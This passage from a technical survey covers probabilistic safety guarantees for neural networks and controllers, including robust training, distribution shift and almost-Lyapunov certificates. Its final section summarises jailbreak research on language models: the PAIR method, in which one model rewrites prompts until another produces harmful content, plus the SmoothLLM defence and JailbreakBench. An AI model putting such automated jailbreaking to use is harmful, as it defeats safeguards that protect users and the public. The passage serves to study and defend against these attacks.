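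| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Text classification (safeNLP) | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, six hidden layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49.0% | 7.0% | 57.0% |

*Share of problems settled within 120 seconds, from Wang and Tsiotras. PROVEN computes linear bounds once without splitting. The last column shows the better of two versions; the CIFAR-10 network is the widest and deepest of its type in the comparison.*

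Splitting the inputs works best in five dimensions, and splitting on the units works best for the larger inputs. But calculating the probability of a region with many flat sides is slow in high dimensions, so the experiments used random sampling to estimate these probabilities. The results therefore hold only with a confidence that is above 1 − 10⁻⁴ for nearly all problems. At β = 10⁻⁴, a direct test would establish a 95% probability of safety with 180 samples if none of them failed, without needing any bounds on the network. BaB-prob would offer a stronger guarantee than testing only if it calculated the region probabilities exactly or bounded them rigorously.

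## What can go wrong when the violation probability is small but not zero?

### When someone chooses the inputs

A bound of ε on the violation probability holds for inputs drawn from P, but an attacker chooses the input deliberately and needs only one that violates the specification, however improbable it is under P.

For example, suppose a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, all the weights have the same size w, and each pixel can change by at most ρ. Under uniform random noise, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 32ρw. An attacker can choose the sign of each change so that none cancel, which moves the sum by up to 3,072ρw, or 96 times as far. If an image's sum is 320ρw from the decision threshold, then by Hoeffding's inequality random noise has less than a one in ten million chance of changing the classification, but an attacker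 can change it using only about a tenth of the permitted change per pixel.

Trained networks can also have violations that random sampling rarely finds but a gradient search finds easily. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8/255. An ordinarily trained network classified 91.31% of images correctly under random perturbations, but only 1.25% when a gradient search chose the perturbations. A second network, trained to withstand most perturbations rather than all, was right on at least 99% of random perturbations for 88.55% of the images, but classified only 0.71% of images correctly under gradient search. So for at least 87.8% of the images, the search found a violation even though the estimated violation probability was 1% or less.

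A small ε gives some protection against an attacker who can only guess at random, because they need about 1/ε attempts to find a violation. It gives very little protection against an attacker who can follow the network's gradients.

### The case for tolerating rare failures

Robey and colleagues deliberately accept a small probability of violation. They argue that adversarial training loses accuracy because it overcompensates for a few rare perturbations. In their experiments, adversarial training reached 84.38% accuracy on clean images, compared with 93.82% for their method.

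The method replaces the highest loss near each image with the loss that only a fraction ε of perturbations exceed. That quantity is hard to minimise, so training uses the average loss over the worst fraction ε instead, which is never smaller. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) and equals

min over α of α + E[max(0, loss − α)]/ε.

The minimisation over α is convex, however complicated the network is. If the loss is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε is 1%, the highest loss is 1, the loss that 1% of perturbations exceed is 0.99, and the CVaR is 0.995. For the controller with the spike, the average over the worst 1% of inputs is about 0.0007, so the spike would have little effect on this kind of training.

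Robey and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the method. They consider two classes of points normally distributed around opposite centres, with perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ρ. A linear classifier that must withstand every perturbation has to allow for a shift of ρ towards the decision boundary. If it may fail on ε = 1% of perturbations, then in 3,072 dimensions it only has to allow for a shift of about 4% of ρ, because a random perturbation rarely points towards the boundary. For any fixed ε above zero, the accuracy lost to robustness therefore shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, but this does not hold for ε = 0. An attacker can still choose a perturbation that shifts a point by the full ρ towards the boundary.

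*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 training methods and concluded that adversarial training usually also gives the best robustness to random noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack | Robust to 99% of noise, among correctly classified images | Robust to 99% of noise, among all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.00% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| On uniform random noise | 94.17% | 0.02% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
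| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.00% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 49.18% | 98.01% | 82.2% |

*CIFAR-10 results from Zhang and colleagues (2025), with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The last column is the product of the clean accuracy and the column before it.*

The ranking of training methods depends on which images one counts. *PRBench* counts only those that the network classifies correctly without noise. Robey and colleagues' code also includes the misclassified images, which *PRBench* calls a possible inconsistency on the grounds that a stable wrong answer isn't robustness. But Robey and colleagues' published formula treats a stable wrong answer as a failure, so including these images is reasonable if the code follows the formula. When all images are counted, training on random noise ranks first and adversarial training last. With noise almost four times as strong, adversarial training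 ranks first whether or not the misclassified images are included.

In the benchmark, CVaR training did slightly worse than ordinary training across all images, whereas Robey and colleagues had reported 88.55% for CVaR training and 79.17% for ordinary training. The reason isn't clear. The benchmark estimated the CVaR from 20 random perturbations per image, and if ε is 1%, 20 draws include at least one of the worst 1% of perturbations only 18% of the time.

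The method in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) makes networks more resistant to noise but less resistant to attacks. Compared with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under strong random noise from 77.03% to 80.62% but lowered accuracy under a gradient attack from 45.80% to 32.53%. The paper's theoretical bound simplifies to Markov's inequality. When the network answers wrongly, the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The probability of error under noise is therefore at most the average loss under noise divided by 0.69. Minimising that average would only require training on random noise, but the practical algorithm trains on attacked images with nearly equal weights, so the bound doesn't really explain its results.

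Tolerating rare failures seems reasonable for sensor noise if a single error does little harm. It is a poor choice for a spam filter, whose inputs come from people trying to defeat it.

### When the distribution changes

Even without an attacker, inputs in deployment may follow a distribution Q that differs from P. If no event is more than M times as likely under Q as under P, the violation probability under Q is at most Mε. The earlier braking controller fails whenever the distance is under 1 m and the speed is over 25 m/s, which happens 2% of the time under the uniform distribution P. If the vehicle in deployment is always within 2 m of an obstacle and faster than 20 m/s, with all such states equally likely, M is 12.5 and the controller fails 25% of the time, the maximum the bound allows. If the vehicle sometimes exceeds 30 m/s, which never happens under P, no finite M exists and the bound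 gives no guarantee.

M can also become too large to be useful when there are many inputs. If 100 independent inputs each have some values that become 1.2 times as likely, M can reach 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million.

Distributionally robust methods protect against every distribution in a chosen set around P. A simple version of the scenario program requires h ≤ 0 throughout a ball of radius r around each sample. The largest h over a ball is still convex in θ if h is, so the scenario theorem applies. With confidence 1 − β, the ball around a new draw from P contains a violation with probability at most ε. This has two consequences for deployment:

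- If the change in conditions moves no input by more than r, the violation probability stays at or below ε.
- If it moves inputs by a distance w on average, some may move further than r, but by Markov's inequality the violation probability is at most ε + w/r.

To keep the second term below 1%, r must be at least 100 times w. The designer has to know w or r beforehand, since samples from P contain no information about Q. Each ball also needs its own inner maximisation, which brings back part of the difficulty of the robust program.

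Nemmour, Schölkopf and Zhu (2021), in *Distributional Robustness Regularized Scenario Optimization with Application to Model Predictive Control*, use approximations based on gradient norms or kernel functions. In a case study, their controller met its constraints under a changed distribution with only a few scenarios, though a case study can't cover every distribution in the set. Conformal prediction has similar extensions. According to *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a robust version isn't too conservative for small changes in distribution, and a weighted version can give tighter results when only the input distribution changes, but with weaker asymptotic guarantees.

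*Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) defines covariate shift as a change in the input distribution while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If a specification depends only on x and θ, any change in the input distribution is a covariate shift, because the same inputs violate the specification and only their probabilities change. But if the specification also depends on an outcome, such as how the vehicle responds to braking on an icy road, the set of violating inputs can change too.

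*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures both effects for a system that answers a request only when it is confident enough. The test data, CLINC, contain requests to a virtual assistant, including some outside its scope. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, only 75.3% of the system's answers were correct. Reweighting the data exactly restored this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting couldn't help when the correct outcomes changed but the requests didn't. After a 5% change of this kind, recalibrating with new labels restored the share of correct answers to 91.3% but roughly halved the number of answers. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system answered nothing. Monitoring detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

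Deploying a new controller can change the distribution of scenarios it faces. For example, other drivers may follow more closely once a car brakes more gently. In *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026), scenarios come from the distribution that the current decision produces, and the scenario program uses them to find a new decision. The theorem bounds the new decision's violation probability under the old distribution, so the bound carries over directly only if the new decision produces the same distribution. An attacker is an extreme case, since the distribution then concentrates on inputs the current network gets wrong, much like the perturbation distribution that Robey and colleagues (2021) derived for training.

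### When the network runs many times

With ε = 0.001, 1,000 independent uses can produce at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Keeping that probability below 1% requires ε of about 0.00001. Guaranteeing this ε at β = 10⁻⁶ takes about 4.8 million scenarios for a convex program with ten variables, or 1.4 million fresh tests without a failure. The confidence parameter β doesn't grow with use because it concerns only the one sample used to design the controller.

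In a control loop, each state depends on the previous one, so the states may be far from independent draws from P. For example, a system's state x might start between 0 and 1 and halve at every step, with a specification that fails for x < 0.001. Under the uniform distribution, the violation probability is 0.1%. But after ten steps x is at most 1/1,024, so every trajectory violates the specification from then on. The dynamics have increased M in the earlier bound to 1,024.

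It is safer to sample whole trajectories, as in the Pick-to-Learn control studies, and to require h ≤ 0 at all T steps. The scenario bound then limits the probability that a run contains any violation. The runs have to be independent of each other, but states within the same run can be dependent.

The designer should sample the disturbances and simulate the controller's response, rather than reuse trajectories recorded with an older controller, because the older controller influenced which states they contain. Simulating the response usually makes the constraint non-convex in the controller's parameters, so the designer would need a compression bound or a test on fresh samples. The guarantee covers only T steps from a starting state drawn from the chosen distribution, and the probability of at least one failure again grows with the number of runs.

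### When a certificate fails on a small set

If a certificate's inequalities fail on even a small set, a trajectory may pass through that set, and the proof of safety no longer works. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky show that one can sometimes repair the proof in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (2018). One application they had in mind was random sampling, which can show that a Lyapunov function V decreases in most states but can't show that it decreases in every state.

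Their theorem considers the band of states where V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. It requires the following:

- Outside a bad set, V falls at a rate of at least aV, for some a > 0.
- Wherever V rises, it rises more slowly than a·c₁.
- The system has no equilibrium in the band.
- The system's motion and the gradient of V both have finite Lipschitz constants.
- Each connected piece of the bad set has a volume below a threshold that depends on these constants.

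Every trajectory that starts slightly inside the band's outer edge then moves inwards until V is slightly above c₁, and V stays near or below that level afterwards.

The proof limits how long a trajectory can stay where V rises. If V rises at some state, the Lipschitz constants imply that a ball around that state belongs to the bad set. As the state moves, this ball sweeps out a tube of fixed radius inside the bad set. The system moves at some minimum speed and can't turn too sharply, so the tube keeps covering new volume. A small piece of the bad set has room only for a short tube, and the decrease in V near the piece's edges outweighs the brief rise in the middle. If the bad set contained an equilibrium, a trajectory could stay there forever without covering new volume.

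In the worked example, the band is a ring between radii 0.7 and 1. The system spirals towards the origin except in a disk of radius 0.01, where trajectories can temporarily move outwards. The disk has an area of 0.000314, just below the threshold of about 0.00039. That threshold is 0.024% of the ring's area. For a fixed V, a test on about 57,000 uniformly drawn states without a failure would show at β = 10⁻⁶ that the bad set is small enough. (In this example some samples would land in the disk, so the test would need to allow failures and use a few million states.)

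Liu and colleagues call the threshold rather conservative. With the same constants, the Lipschitz argument from the section on guarantees at every input would rule out any rise in V away from the edges of the ring if the bad area were below about 0.000087. The theorem's threshold is only about 4.4 times as large. It also shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables, because it is proportional to the volume of the tube's cross-section. With the example's tube radius of 0.0021 and ten state variables, that volume would be of the order of 10⁻²⁴.

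The theorem covers only deterministic systems. A path driven by Brownian noise has no limit on its speed or curvature, so the tube argument doesn't work for the noisy systems that Kong and colleagues study. The theorem also requires V to fall throughout a band. An ordinary barrier certificate restricts the motion only where the barrier equals zero, so a trajectory that passes through one small gap may reach an unsafe state. Samari and colleagues describe k-inductive barrier certificates, which allow up to k − 1 limited one-step rises as long as the value doesn't increase over k steps, but these weaker conditions must still hold everywhere.

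### Can these methods be used for language models?

Robust training is hard to apply to a model that writes free text. The set of inputs is finite but too large to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. A small ball around a prompt isn't a natural choice of X either, because changing one word can reverse the prompt's meaning. The specification is also rarely a formula. A rule against helping with crimes needs a judge, often a second language model, so a sound bound on h would have to cover the first model, every text it might write and the judge. Language models are also typically far larger than the small vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition, which had at most 76,000 parameters.

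Sampling is much easier. A scenario can be a prompt together with the random choices the model makes while writing, and h can be the judge's score. If 1,375 fresh prompts produce no violation, then ε = 1% at β = 10⁻⁶, whatever the size of the model. But this only bounds the violations that the judge detects. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compares six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. Even if a random human audit of 100 responses found no missed violations, the judge could be missing violations in up to 4.5% of all responses, at 99% confidence, so the audit would limit the guarantee far more than the automated test.

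Attackers are also a practical problem for language models. Robey's thesis describes PAIR, in which one language model rewrites a prompt until another produces harmful content. In the reported experiments, finding a successful prompt took 34 seconds on average and cost about $0.03. The thesis also presents SmoothLLM, a defence that queries the model with randomly altered copies of the prompt, and JailbreakBench, which tests attacks on 100 kinds of harmful request with Llama-3-70B as the judge. The success rates are useful for comparing attacks and defences, but the requests aren't random draws from the prompts a model receives in use, so scenario theory can't convert the rates into a violation level.

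Pick-to-Learn gives a valid bound for the language model DistilBERT, but the model is used there to classify reviews, not to write text. When a model holds conversations or carries out tasks, its later inputs depend on its earlier outputs. Each scenario would then have to be a whole conversation or task, and retraining the model could change the distribution of those scenarios.
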